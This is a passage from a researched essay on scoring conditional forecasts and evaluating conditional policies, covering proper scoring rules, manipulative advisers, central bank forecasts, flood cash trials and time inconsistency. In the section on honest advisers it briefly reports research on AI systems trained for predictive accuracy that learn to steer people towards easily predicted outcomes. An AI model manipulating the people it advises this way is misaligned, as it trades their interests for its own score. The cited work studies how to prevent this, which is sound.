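On this view, someone who says "if A, then B, 70%" is stating the terms of a bet that is void if A does not happen. De Finetti therefore gave conditional statements a third value, besides true and false.

In 1976 the philosopher David Lewis proved that a conditional forecast, such as a 60% chance that ministers will approve a new barrier if there is a bad report, cannot in general be the probability of a statement that is true or false even when no bad report comes. Suppose there were a statement S whose probability always equalled P(B|A), whatever a person knew. Someone who learned that ministers had approved the barrier would have to put S at 100%, because approval would then be certain with or without a bad report. Someone who learned that ministers had refused would have to put S at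 0%. S is therefore certain if there is an approval and impossible if there is not, so its probability must be the overall chance of an approval, which is 32%, rather than the required 60%. The two figures can agree only if the report makes no difference to the chance of approval, in which case a conditional forecast is unnecessary.

Two obvious candidates for S fail. "Either there is no bad report or ministers approve" has an 88% chance of being true, and "there is a bad report and ministers approve" has an 18% chance. A grader who used the first would mark every forecast conditional on a pause correct if no pause happened.

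Lewis's proof assumes that the statement means the same thing for everyone and that its probability still equals P(B|A) as people learn more. Some philosophers avoid the result by letting the statement's meaning depend on what the speaker knows, but a grader would then need separate criteria for each forecaster. There may also be a fact about what ministers would have done after a bad report, but its probability is a causal estimate, which in the pause example was 6.3% when the conditional forecast was 42%.

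### Grading only when the condition occurs

The usual practice follows de Finetti. Graders score the forecast if A occurs and drop it otherwise. Let q be the true value of P(B|A) and f the forecaster's answer, and let the penalty be the squared gap between f and what happened (1 if B happens, 0 if not). The average penalty is

P(A) × [q(1 − q) + (f − q)²]

The forecaster cannot control q(1 − q), which measures how hard the outcome is to predict. The other term is the forecaster's own error, which is zero when f equals q. The scoring rule is therefore proper, meaning that forecasters do best by reporting their true probability, provided that they cannot influence whether A happens.

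The drawback is that few forecasts are ever scored. If a planner collects 100 forecasts with unrelated conditions, each with a 1.5% chance of occurring, an average of 1.5 will be scored, and there is a 22% chance that none will. If all 100 share one condition, such as a pause, there is a 98.5% chance that none will be scored.

One or two scores are almost no evidence of skill. Suppose one forecaster correctly says 70% every time and another always says 50%. Their average penalties are 0.21 and 0.25, but single results vary so much that the planner needs about 84 scores before the gap is twice its standard error. If each condition has a 1.5% chance of occurring, getting 84 scores takes about 5,600 questions. Forecasters also have little reason to work hard, because a 20-point error raises the expected penalty by 0.04 if the condition occurs, but by only 0.0006 averaged over whether it occurs.

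Asking for P(A) and P(A and B) instead seems to help, because both questions always get an answer. But suppose the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. If both A and B happen, it is

−log P(A and B) = −log P(A) − log P(B|A)

If A does not happen, the penalty depends only on P(A). The planner learns nothing more about P(B|A) than before.

A planner can get more scores by asking the same people about more likely conditions. If each condition has a 30% chance of occurring, 100 forecasts would produce about 30 scores. These would show how good the forecasters are in general, but someone who is good at predicting what happens after a barrier inspection may be bad at predicting what happens after an act of Congress.

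### When the forecast affects the choice

When decision-makers act on forecasts, forecasters influence whether the condition occurs. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives an example in which officials order social distancing whenever a forecast puts the chance of many COVID-19 cases above 50%, and distancing always works. A forecast above 50% then leads to few cases and any other forecast leads to many, so every possible forecast is wrong. But the conditional forecasts "many cases without distancing" and "few cases with distancing" are both correct, whatever the officials do. This works only if the forecast affects cases solely through the officials' decision. If it also frightens people into staying at home, the number of cases without distancing depends on the forecast.

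A conditional forecast has a right answer even if its condition never occurs, but scoring only the chosen option can reward an adviser for giving wrong ones. Suppose an adviser knows that option X succeeds half the time and option Y one time in ten. The client picks whichever option the adviser rates higher and penalizes the forecast for that option by its squared error. If the adviser is honest, the client picks X and the average penalty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the adviser claims that X has only a 5% chance, the client picks Y and the average penalty is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The lie reduces the client's chance of success from 50% to 10%. The client can't detect it from the adviser's record, because nobody tries X and the forecasts for Y are perfectly calibrated.

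This adviser does best when the chosen option is certain to fail, because the penalty is then zero. Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) raises the same concern about AI systems trained to predict accurately, which could learn to steer people towards whatever is easiest to predict.

Traders in a conditional market can face the same temptation. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company that will invest in solar or wind power, whichever the market rates more likely to make a profit. The market gives solar a 2/3 chance and wind a 2/5 chance. The last trader agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. Traders earn money only by improving the forecast for the chosen option. If this trader corrects the solar forecast honestly, the company picks wind and the trader earns nothing, having left the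 wind forecast unchanged. If the trader also claims that wind cannot make a profit, the company picks solar, the worse investment, and the trader is paid for correcting the solar forecast.

Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that if the client always takes the option that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike makes honesty the adviser's best policy. Boeken and colleagues showed that if the client might react to forecasts in any way at all, ordinary scoring rules can reward lies even about the option the client chooses.

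The problem arises only when the decision determines which forecasts can be scored. The river town's barriers do not affect whether the river rises, so the council can score every alert, including those it did not act on.

### Keeping advisers honest

The last section described making some choices at random. Chen and colleagues showed that this keeps an adviser honest if the client divides each penalty by the chance of the choice that led to it. Suppose the client takes the option that looks better 90% of the time and the other one 10% of the time. An honest adviser's average penalty is

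0.9 × (0.25/0.9) + 0.1 × (0.09/0.1) = 0.34

The weights cancel, so the adviser's average penalty is the same as if the client had tried both options. The adviser no longer gains by steering the client towards Y. Rating X at 5%, for example, raises the average penalty on X to 0.45 and the total to 0.54. Chen and colleagues compare the method to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students have reason to study everything if any question might be marked and rarely marked questions count for more.

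In the example, the client then succeeds 46% of the time instead of 50%. Reducing the chance of picking Y to 1% raises the success rate to 49.6%, but it multiplies every penalty on Y by 100. An honest adviser would then have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a penalty of 81, and few people would accept those terms.

*Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, avoids random choices by giving the adviser a stake in the result. Suppose the client offers 99 shares that each pay $1 if the recommended option succeeds. The first costs 1 cent, the second 2 cents, and so on. An adviser who thinks X has a 50% chance of success and Y a 10% chance can recommend X, buy every share that costs less than 50 cents and expect a profit of $12.25. Recommending Y would reduce the expected profit to at most 45 cents. The adviser therefore recommends X, and the client can infer from the number of shares bought that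 the adviser puts X's chance of success at about 50%.

Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that a scheme guaranteeing a good recommendation can give the adviser a strict reason to be honest about the average value of the recommended option, but not about how widely its results might vary. Any extra reward for accuracy about that variation would favour predictable options. With several advisers, the client must also stop them from betting against the project, because an adviser who profits from failure has a reason to recommend badly.

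Boeken and colleagues found a partial way around this limit. If the client knows that the options differ in value by more than some amount, an accuracy bonus no bigger than that amount is safe. In this example, X is worth 0.4 more than Y, so a bonus of at most 0.3 could never make recommending Y worthwhile.

Paying by results requires the client to put a value on every outcome, which is easy for a company's profits but hard for a flood that might kill people. Hudson therefore scores each adviser by their ordinary accuracy score minus the average of the others' scores. If X is harder to predict than Y, it is harder for all of them, so the difference cancels out and nobody gains by steering the client.

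The client also has to believe the most optimistic forecast for each option. If one adviser forecasts 5% for X and the other honestly forecasts 50%, the client still picks X, and the liar's average penalty is 0.2 higher than the honest adviser's. The advisers cannot gain as a group by colluding, because one adviser's gain is another's loss. In Hudson's experiments in a simple artificial environment, this kind of training made models more accurate and could remove manipulative behaviour they had already learned.

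The proof assumes all the advisers know the true probabilities. In practice, because the client believes the most optimistic forecast, one adviser who sincerely but wrongly gives Y a 60% chance can make the client choose Y. The method seems most promising where a client can cheaply consult several well-informed forecasters, such as different AI models. A company with a clear financial goal would probably do better to give its adviser shares.

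### Grading without an outcome

All these schemes need the client to choose something and observe the result. For questions whose answers will never be observed, Karger and colleagues developed reciprocal scoring, which grades forecasters on how well they predict other forecasters' answers. For example, two groups might estimate how many deaths a school closure would have prevented, without talking to each other. Each person is scored on how close they come to the other group's typical answer. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15*, if everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to converge on.

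Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on questions whose answers they could check. They randomly assigned some forecasters to reciprocal scoring and others to a proper scoring rule based on what happened. The two groups were equally accurate, and both were more accurate than a control group. This is encouraging, but the method is meant for questions that nobody can check, and the experiment cannot show that it works equally well on those.

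The method gives forecasters no reason to use what only they know. An engineer who has seen a crack in a barrier might think the barrier has an 80% chance of failing. If the other group hasn't heard about the crack and will probably say 40%, the engineer scores best by saying 40% too. Two groups can also score well by making the same mistake. For example, both might give a conditional forecast when the policymaker needs a causal one, so the question has to specify which kind to give.

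Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose reciprocal scoring for forecasts of long-range scenarios and of how much different measures would reduce a risk. They argue that modest improvements in these forecasts, even if useful only for planning one to five years ahead, would save an enormous number of lives on average. That estimate depends on how large the risks are, which forecasters disagree about.

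Researchers can also ask the question about a simulated world, which they can rerun. IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* describes a programme that did this for the US intelligence community. After an intelligence failure, reviewers may conclude that analysts would have avoided it by double-checking their assumptions. Agencies often base their lessons on such forecasts about things that never happened. Because nobody can rerun history to check them, IARPA had hundreds of people predict outcomes in complex simulations.

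Lee and colleagues use the same approach in the simulated epidemic and the strategy game, Freeciv, described in the last section. Researchers can impose a condition in a simulation, so they can score a forecast even if its condition had only a 1.5% chance of occurring.

A simulation tests a forecaster's skill, not the accuracy of a particular forecast about the real world. Someone who can predict what follows a war in Freeciv has shown some ability to reason about changed circumstances, but in a world with fixed and fairly simple rules. If two forecasters have no record on real conditions, it would still be sensible to prefer the one who did better in the simulation.

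### Forecasts that assume an interest rate

The Bank of England forecasts inflation up to three years ahead, assuming that its interest rate will follow the path financial markets expect. The rate hardly ever follows that path exactly, so a grader who required an exact match would drop almost every forecast. But unlike a yes-or-no condition, an interest rate can differ slightly from the one assumed, and a grader can try to correct for the difference.

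Suppose a central bank forecasts 2% inflation in two years if its rate stays at 3%. It then raises the rate to 5%, and inflation turns out to be 4%. The error has two parts:

actual inflation − forecast = effect × (actual rate − assumed rate) + remaining error

If each extra point on the rate lowers inflation by half a point, the higher rate lowered inflation by one point. The raw error is two points, but the remaining error is three because the higher rate offset part of the forecast error. If each extra point lowers inflation by only 0.2 points, the remaining error is 2.4.

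The result therefore depends on an effect that is hard to measure. Central banks raise rates when inflation is unexpectedly high, so a simple comparison can make it look as if high rates cause inflation. *Forecasts and Inflation Reports* (Faust and Leeper, 2005) describes a test by Faust and Wright that avoids this problem. It estimates the effect using only the part of the gap between the assumed and actual rates that was predictable when the bank made its forecast. For a forecast that assumes an unchanged rate, this could be the change that markets already expected. The test then checks whether anything else known at the time helps predict the remaining error, which would mean the forecasters failed to use information they had.

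The test needs a lot of data. Even if a third of the variation in a bank's errors were predictable, a share Faust and Leeper consider implausibly high, a test with three predictors would give a p-value of 0.27 after 12 quarterly reports. The p-value would fall below 0.05 only after about 24 reports, or six years.

The Bank also publishes a forecast that assumes a constant rate. Comparing it with the market-path forecast shows how strongly the Bank thinks rates affect inflation. Faust and Leeper made this comparison for forecasts from 1998 onwards and found that the implied effects varied widely between reports and often changed sign from one quarter to the next. For most of the published record, the constant-rate forecasts also had inflation returning to its target, which implied that the rate didn't need to change. Yet the Bank changed the rate regularly and predictably, so it is doubtful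 that these forecasts described what staff really expected at a constant rate.

Coroneo (2025), in *Forecasting for monetary policy*, compared the Bank's inflation forecasts for 2014 to 2023 with two simple alternatives, one that assumes inflation will stay at its latest value and one that extrapolates from its past behaviour. The figures below are average absolute errors in percentage points.

| Period | Quarters ahead | Bank of England | Latest value | Extrapolation |
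|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–2018 | 4 | 0.87 | 1.32 | 1.09 |
| 2014–2018 | 12 | 0.88 | 2.23 | 1.35 |
| 2019–2023 | 4 | 2.39 | 3.09 | 2.80 |
| 2019–2023 | 12 | 3.06 | 3.56 | 2.93 |

The Bank was usually more accurate, but with only 20 quarters in each period, many of the differences could be due to chance. For 2019 to 2023, by average absolute error, the Bank did significantly better than repeating the latest value at every horizon, and better than extrapolation up to a year ahead. Its advantage is less clear by average squared error, which gives much more weight to the huge errors of 2022.

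Coroneo also compared the Bank with about 30 outside forecasters from the UK Treasury's survey and found almost no difference, perhaps partly because the outside forecasters assumed the market's interest-rate path too.

These tests treat the Bank's forecasts as unconditional. Coroneo does not correct for the assumed interest-rate path, although the market expectations behind it were often wrong. In 2010 and 2011, for example, markets expected rate rises that never came. More recently, they expected lower rates than the Bank set. Higher rates should have held inflation down, yet from 2019 to 2023 it averaged 2.2 points above the Bank's forecasts from two years earlier. The Bank's forecasts for the assumed path were therefore probably worse than the raw errors suggest.

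Some central banks avoid the difficulty by basing their forecasts on the interest-rate path they expect to follow. Norway's started doing this in 2005, and New Zealand's had done so for years. Their forecasts are then close to plain predictions, which anyone can grade without estimating the effect of a different rate. Other banks worry that the public will treat the path as a promise. Faust and Leeper compare these banks to a bus driver who tells passengers how long the journey would take at 60 and at 80 miles an hour, but not when the bus will probably arrive.

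*Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024), a review by the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, recommended scenarios that can divide past forecast errors into those due to judgement, assumed conditions and other causes. Staff could, for instance, rerun an old forecast with the interest rates and energy prices that actually occurred. They would need the old model and a record of every manual adjustment to its results. Bernanke found that outdated software and years of makeshift fixes limited the staff's ability to produce such scenarios. The review did not ask the Bank to publish its own interest rate path.

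## Testing whether a conditional policy works

A rule can fail even with excellent forecasts, because the action does little good or the money arrives late. Testing a conditional policy means checking separately whether the action helps when the rule fires, whether the rule fires at the right times, and whether having the rule beats deciding case by case. Relief agencies have the best evidence on whether the action helps, since they can pay some villages early and others late and compare them.

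### Cash released on flood forecasts

In *Fast Action for Floods* (2025), Christian, Dunsch and colleagues report two randomised trials of WFP programmes in Nepal and Bangladesh. The researchers randomly assigned villages to get the same one-off cash payment either as soon as the flood rule was triggered or weeks later. Both groups received flood warnings, so the trials test the timing of the cash and not the value of the warning.

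The International Rescue Committee (IRC), an aid organisation, ran a similar trial in a conflict-affected part of Nigeria.

| | Nepal | Bangladesh | North-east Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2022 | 2024 | 2022 |
| Size | 138 villages | 300 villages | 1,450 households |
| Payment | $115 | $41 | $450 |
| Early cash | From two days after the flood peak | From two days before the peak | Before the flood |
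| Later cash | About six weeks after the peak | About a month after the peak | Early November, after the flood |

In Nepal and Bangladesh, the researchers first surveyed households while the comparison villages were still waiting for their money. On average across the two countries, households with early cash scored 1.1 points (2.4%) higher on food consumption. The score measures how often a household eats different kinds of food and gives more weight to nutritious ones. Much of the gain came from eating more meat. An index of harmful coping, such as cutting back on meals, was 1.1 points (6.8%) lower. Early cash also improved scores for anxiety and depression by 0.10 standard deviations and for life satisfaction by 0.18. In Bangladesh, the early group had saved about $3 more and borrowed about $9 less, together over a quarter of the payment.

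The food result is less certain than the others. The pooled estimate has a p-value of 0.06 and comes mostly from Nepal, where the payment covered 80% of a household's minimum monthly food spending. In Bangladesh the payment covered 39%, and the gain of 0.5 points could easily be due to chance. The evidence on harmful coping is much stronger (p = 0.004).

After the comparison villages received their cash, the two groups were about equally well fed and satisfied with life. Christian and colleagues interpret this as a pure gain from paying early, because households were better off for some weeks and lost nothing afterwards. The data support this fairly well, since the margin of error at the second survey rules out the early group being more than about 0.4 points behind on the food score, much less than its earlier lead. The one lasting difference was in Bangladesh, where harmful coping was still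 4% lower in the early group at the last survey.

Equal results could also mean that both payments had stopped helping. To check, the researchers had a third group of Bangladeshi villages wait two months for their cash. At the second survey this group had not yet been paid, and the early group scored 2.25 points higher on food. The early payment was therefore still helping about six weeks after it arrived.

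None of this shows that an agency needs a forecast. In Nepal, the "early" cash started to arrive two days after the river peaked. About 46% of the early group had it three days after the peak, and over 90% within two weeks. An agency could match this without a forecast if it had a list of recipients and money ready, and paid as soon as a gauge showed a flood. Only the Bangladesh trial tested cash that arrived before the peak. It is unclear how fast the rule worked there, because the paper gives two dates for WFP's trigger. The money went out 16 days after the trigger was met if the date was 18 June, or the same day if it was 4 July.

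The Nigerian households received about 11 times as much as those in Bangladesh, and some used the money differently. According to IRC's *Impacts of anticipatory cash to small-holder farmers and livestock owners*, 57% of those paid before the flood invested in productive assets such as livestock, compared with 44% of those paid after. Those paid before also took more steps to protect themselves, such as harvesting early and stockpiling food. *Anticipatory cash transfers for climate resilience*, by Balana, Adeyanju and colleagues, found that early cash reduced harmful ways of coping but had no significant effect on spending on food or anything else.

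The gap in investment may partly reflect how long people had the money. Because the flood season was long and access was difficult, IRC paid the comparison group in early November, about two months later than planned and only a month before the final survey. Families who received $450 before the flood had much more time to invest it, for example by buying a goat.

### What the trials leave out

The floods came in all three trials. In Nepal and Bangladesh, the researchers also chose the recipients in both groups before the flood. An agency that waits can normally see which houses are under water, but here the late payments had no such advantage in reaching the right people. Christian and colleagues acknowledge that their results therefore leave out targeting errors.

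A small calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose an agency has money for a fixed number of households. Let h be the share of households paid early that are then flooded, and let u be the value of the cash to a household that stays dry, as a fraction of its value to a flooded household paid late. If late aid always finds flooded households, paying early is better only if it makes the cash worth more to a flooded household by a proportion of at least

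g = (1 − h)(1 − u)/h

If 60% of the households paid early are flooded and dry households get half the value, early cash must be worth 33% more than late cash. If 90% are flooded, it needs to be worth only 6% more. The trials suggest that g is above zero, but they don't measure it on a single scale, and they don't measure h at all.

Programme evaluations cover more countries but offer weaker evidence. *Getting Ahead of Humanitarian Crises*, which Germany's foreign office commissioned from the research institute GPPi to evaluate its own spending on early action, calls the evidence of reduced losses "unambiguous". GPPi drew on documents, 152 expert interviews, 129 survey responses from partner organisations, and visits to Ethiopia, Kenya and Mozambique. Many of the people consulted run the programmes or receive help from them, and none could observe what would have happened without early help.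 The finding that communities prefer to receive help early is more convincing, because people can report their own preferences more reliably. GPPi was less positive about cost, concluding that the programmes had not yet reached their full potential for efficiency.

Routine monitoring mostly counts the people reached. Anticipation Hub's *Anticipatory action reached 9.6 million people in 2025* (2026) reports that almost $120 million was released that year, or about $12.50 a person. In *Financing Early Warning Systems That Deliver and Endure* (2026), Fakhruddin and Ward of the Green Climate Fund complain that such indicators seldom show whether anyone could act on a warning. In the Red Cross figures in the next section, for example, 108,217 of the 176,736 people reached by five activations had received a warning through social media.

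### Whether the rule fires at the right times

In July 2024, WFP sent early cash to the Bangladeshi villages in the trial. That same month, the Bangladesh Red Crescent's rule stopped after its first stage, and nobody received cash under it. The two rules had different triggers and may have covered different stretches of river, so both decisions could have been right. Judging them would require knowing which of the households covered by each rule were flooded, including those covered by the Red Crescent's rule.

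IFRC's *Pilot phase Review* (2025) reports how its simplified flood, cold and heat rules performed. IFRC introduced these rules in 2022 to give national societies easier access to funding for early action. By June 2025 it had approved 21, of which five had been activated. The hazard followed in Kazakhstan, Nigeria and Greece, but not in Nepal or Djibouti. In two of the three cases where it did, the activation came much closer to the event than planned, so only one of the five activations had both a real hazard and roughly the intended lead time.

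The agency should also time its own procedures, as Djibouti shows. The trigger was met on 14 November 2023, and the national society announced it the next day. IFRC's money arrived seven days later, when the society had almost finished its early actions using its own funds. The flood never came, but if it had, a society without its own cash would have acted too late despite a correct forecast.

An activation record also omits the disasters that the rule missed. In September 2025, severe floods struck Pakistan but did not meet the trigger in the simplified rule there, which covered the Kabul river. In the province of Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, the damage came mainly from cloudbursts and flash floods outside the rule's area. Whether this counts as a miss depends on whether one is judging the trigger or the choice of river. Activation records supply only the hits and false alarms in the table used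 earlier to choose a trigger. Agencies can fill in the misses and correct rejections by listing every disaster in the country, whether or not any rule covered it.

### How little rare events can show

After three hits in five, the long-run success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 95%. Rules for rare events produce data slowly. A trigger expected to fire once in five years has an 11% chance of never firing in ten (0.8¹⁰), even if it works as designed. A planner who sees no activations in ten years therefore can't tell whether the trigger is too strict or the river has been calm.

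Suppose a donor wants to know whether 70% of a rule's activations are followed by the hazard, or only 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the donor needs about 47 activations. Collecting that many would take about 235 years on one river, and more than 20 years across ten similar rivers with the same kind of trigger.

Pooling helps if the pool is large. Anticipation Hub counted 146 activations in 54 countries in 2025, and at that rate 47 activations would accumulate in about four months. But these rules cover different hazards and use different triggers. A pooled 70% could be a mixture of rules that are right 90% of the time and rules that are right 50% of the time, and a district official would not learn which kind theirs is. One weather system can also set off several rules, and those activations are not independent tests.

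Near misses and intermediate steps provide more data. Each time the forecast comes close to the trigger, the agency can check how far the river rose and whether the forecast overstated it. In a year without a flood, it can measure how long a practice payment takes. The agency can therefore test the forecast and the payment system separately, without waiting for a disaster.

### Testing a trigger on past forecasts

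The most common shortcut is to run today's forecasting system on past weather and see when the trigger would have fired. Forecasters call the results reforecasts or hindcasts. They are much better than waiting for new floods, but a 20-year record contains only about four one-in-five-year floods. A trigger that catches all four could still have a true hit rate as low as 47%, because a trigger with that rate would catch four in a row about 5% of the time.

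Searching for the best trigger makes this worse. A useless indicator that picks four years out of 20 at random has a 1.3% chance of picking at least three of the four flood years. If a planner tries 50 such indicators, there is about a 49% chance that at least one will do so and look excellent, with at most one false alarm. Variants of the same forecast overlap, so trying 50 of them carries less risk than trying 50 independent indicators, but the planner should still report how many triggers they tried.

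Testing a rule against past records can also make it look better than it is, if the test assumes that the agency would have acted on time. A reforecast would have counted Djibouti's trigger as a false alarm without showing that the money took seven days to arrive. Planners can correct for this by using the delays from real activations instead of those in the plan. IFRC recommends expert reviews soon after each activation, since some of the lead times its rules assumed have proved unrealistic.

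IFRC also wants to clarify when a society may activate a rule even though its formal trigger has not been met. This could prevent some misses, but a test on past forecasts would then cover only the formal trigger, because nobody can reconstruct which exceptions officials would have made.

### Having a rule or deciding each time

The cash trials compared early payments with late ones. They did not compare an agency that has a rule with one that judges each flood as it comes, and an agency without a rule could also pay early. The contrast between Cuba and Jamaica during Hurricane Melissa is closer to the right comparison, but it involves only one storm.

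In Pakistan, judgement helped a rule work. A fuller Red Cross rule for the country was awaiting IFRC's final approval when river levels met its triggers on 29 and 31 August 2025. IFRC could not release money under a rule it had not approved, but the German Red Cross and the German foreign office funded the response, so the triggers worked even though the rule was not formally in force.

Rules also take time and money to maintain, and many never fire. Most of IFRC's simplified rules take six to twelve months to develop. Approval takes another 205 days on average after submission, and the rules last at most two years. If a trigger fires once in five years on average, a two-year rule has a 64% chance of expiring unused. IFRC's reviewers recommend extending the rules to five years, which would cut that chance to 33%. A fair comparison with case-by-case decisions has to count the preparation for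 all the rules, including those that expire unused. It should also count the preparation's other benefits, such as lists of vulnerable households that an agency can use in any emergency.

A fund that plans to write rules for 40 similar districts, but can manage only 20 at a time, could test the rules' value by choosing the first 20 by lot and comparing the two groups. If each district has a damaging flood one year in five, each group would have about four floods a year. A few of these would be enough to show whether rules bring payments forward by a month. Showing that people eat better would take far longer, because the trials in Nepal and Bangladesh needed thousands of households to detect a 2.4% difference.

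### Simulated rules and real people

When a real trial is impossible, researchers compare rules in a simulation. A team including Haoxiang Yang and Lauren Ancel Meyers did this to design the COVID-19 alert levels that guided policy in Austin, Texas, from May 2020, and published the work in 2021. The level depended on the number of new COVID-19 patients admitted to hospital each day. The team looked for triggers that would very probably keep intensive care units from overflowing while minimizing the time spent under strict measures. In the simulations, rules based on other indicators, such as the share of intensive care beds occupied, which France used, were either stricter than necessary or took effect too late.

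The simulation assumed that people would comply with the measures at each level. But orders from the state governor limited what the city could enforce, and many people stay at home when they see hospitals filling up, whatever the official level. Austin's results therefore reflect the rule, the governor's decisions and residents' own caution. A model that attributes all of that caution to the alert will overestimate the rule's effect.

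The economist Robert Lucas made a more general version of this objection in 1976, now called the Lucas critique. Past data show how people behaved under past policies. A new rule changes what people expect and therefore how they behave, so past patterns may not hold under it. For example, data from a period of stable prices may show that unemployment falls when inflation rises. If a government then deliberately raises inflation to reduce unemployment, workers may come to expect it and demand higher wages, and the pattern may disappear.

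The river town could have the same problem. On past data, preparing after an alert costs 4.26 million a season, compared with 6 million for doing nothing. Suppose the rule makes the riverside feel so safe that people put up more buildings there, and the damage from every flood grows by half. The barriers still prevent three quarters of it. The town's expected cost is now

0.24 × (6 + 7.5) + 0.06 × 30 + 0.07 × 6 = 5.46 million

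If we ignore the value of the new buildings, over two thirds of the saving is lost. Testing the rule on past floods would not reveal this, because people built on those riversides when the rule was not in place.

Simulations can include such reactions, but only if the modeller knows how strong they are. The flood trials provide little evidence of this, because each household received a single payment and so had no reason to change where it lived or whether it saved for the next flood. A family that expects cash after every alert might behave quite differently.

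### Judging past interest-rate decisions

Central banks have longer records than relief agencies, and economists have recently found a way to evaluate them that is less exposed to the Lucas critique. *Evaluating Policy Institutions* (Barnichon and Mesters, 2024) uses it to assess American monetary policy from 1879 to 2019. The aim was to separate good policy from good luck, because a banking panic will worsen a central bank's results however well the bank reacts.

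The method starts with estimates of how inflation and unemployment respond to disturbances such as panics or jumps in energy prices, given the central bank's usual reaction, and how they respond to surprise changes in the interest rate. In many economic models, people respond to the path of interest rates they expect in the same way whether a rule or a surprise produced it. Researchers can then use the effects of past surprises to estimate the effects of a different rule, without a full model of the economy. The method fails if a new rule also changes behaviour in other ways, for instance how often firms revise their prices.

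Suppose a panic leaves inflation 1 point below target and unemployment 2 points above. A surprise rise of one point in the interest rate lowers inflation by half a point and raises unemployment by half a point. If the bank minimises the sum of the squared gaps, the best change to the rate is

−[(−0.5 × −1) + (0.5 × 2)] / (0.5² + 0.5²) = −3

The bank should therefore have set the rate three points lower. Both inflation and unemployment would then have been half a point too high, and the loss would have fallen from 5 to 0.5. Barnichon and Mesters call the avoidable loss, here 4.5, the distance to minimum loss. The real calculation does the same over 30 quarters for each of five kinds of disturbance.

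They found that the Federal Reserve's response to financial panics between 1913 and 1941 was much too tight. The avoidable loss was 27.7 on their scale, compared with 0.1 for 1990 to 2019, a period that includes the 2008 crisis. The average size of the mistake was about the same in 1879–1912, when there was no Federal Reserve, in 1913–1941 and in 1954–1984. It fell by about two thirds only after 1990. Inflation and unemployment were far worse under the early Federal Reserve than in the period before it, but much of that difference came from larger disturbances.

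Barnichon and Mesters separately estimated the harm from the Federal Reserve's surprises, meaning moves that its usual reaction does not explain. These did great damage before 1941 and much less after the war, even though the usual reaction had barely improved. Steadier behaviour was therefore beneficial in itself. But a move that surprises researchers may have been a sensible response to information they lack, so the estimate does not show that rules are better than case-by-case decisions.

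The historical evidence is more limited than 140 years of data suggests. For 1913 to 1941, Barnichon and Mesters identified surprises from only five episodes. The disturbances they studied explain about 60% of the total loss, and they did not evaluate the rest. They also had to identify interest-rate surprises differently in each period, using gold discoveries before 1913 and movements in financial markets after 1990, though an alternative method applied to all four periods gave similar results.

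### When the estimated effect is noisy

A planner might also want to use such estimates to choose the next action. Montiel Olea, Plagborg-Møller and Wolf (2026), in *Optimal Policy With Noisy Sufficient Statistics*, show that this can be worse than doing nothing. Suppose a central bank wants to lower inflation by 1 point, and each 1-point rise in the interest rate lowers it by 0.5 points. The right rise is 2 points. If a noisy estimate puts the effect at 0.1, the formula recommends a rise of 10 points, and inflation falls by 5, a bigger miss than if the bank had done nothing. The formula recommends the largest actions when the estimated effect is close to zero, which is when the evidence that the action works is weakest.

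Their remedy is an old one that shrinks the action according to how uncertain the estimate is. With an estimated effect X, a standard error s and a desired change y, the cautious rule is

action = Xy / (X² + s²)

With a standard error of 0.3, the estimate of 0.1 now leads to a rise of 1 point instead of 10. An estimate of 0.5 leads to a rise of about 1.5 points instead of 2, so caution makes the rise too small when the estimate is right.

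Montiel Olea and colleagues tested both rules on 10,000 simulated histories based on American data. In a typical history the rules did about equally well, and the cautious rule had the smaller loss 49.8% of the time. But the ordinary formula occasionally did very badly, and it was often about twice as likely as the cautious rule to do more harm than leaving the interest rate alone. On average, the cautious rule reduced the loss by as much as avoiding an extra half point of inflation or unemployment for five years would. Applied to the actual American estimates, it reduced the recommended changes by about 30%.

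They also proved that if a policymaker has several targets and cares only about the worst case, the best choice is to ignore the data and do nothing. They don't recommend this, because the cautious rule does much better when the estimates are good, and with a single policy instrument its worst-case expected loss is only about 10% higher than that of doing nothing.

Economists often prefer an estimation method that gives steady results with a small systematic error. For choosing an action, Montiel Olea and colleagues also recommend a noisier method with less systematic error, because the cautious rule allows for noise but not for systematic error. The Nigerian trial could contain a systematic error. If part of the 13-point gap in investment arose because early households had the money for longer, repeating the trial with more households would make the estimate more precise but would not remove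 the error.

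## Keeping, revising and abandoning a rule

A rule that does well in tests helps only if the organisation follows it when its condition is met, and by then following it may look like a mistake. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that this can happen even to well-meaning policymakers who know exactly what their actions will do. People act on what they expect a government to do later, and once they have acted, the government's best choice may no longer be the one it announced. If people foresee this, they don't believe the announcement. Economists call this time inconsistency.

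One of Kydland and Prescott's examples is a flood plain. Suppose the river town has empty meadows by the water, and families would gain 5 million in total from building there instead of elsewhere. Without a levee, floods would do 12 million of damage to the new houses. The council announces that it will never build a levee, which would keep families away if they believed it. But once the houses are there, a levee that costs 8 million and prevents 12 million of damage is worth building. Families expect the council to give in, so they build, and the council pays for the levee. The town as a whole is 3 million worse off than if the meadows had stayed empty. A law against building there would have prevented the loss.

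Their main example is inflation. Unemployment, u, depends on whether inflation, x, is higher or lower than people expected, xᵉ:

u = u* + λ(xᵉ − x)

Here u* is the unemployment rate when people's expectations are right, and λ measures how much a surprise matters. Suppose u* is 5%, λ is 0.5, and the central bank wants to minimise x² + 8u, where both rates are in per cent. The bank's loss is then:

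| | People expect 0% inflation | People expect 2% inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Bank delivers 0% | 40 | 48 |
| Bank delivers 2% | 36 | 44 |

The bank does better by delivering 2% inflation, whatever people expect. People know this, so they expect 2%, and the bank's loss is 44. Unemployment is still 5%, so the extra inflation achieves nothing. If the bank had to deliver 0%, its loss would be 40.

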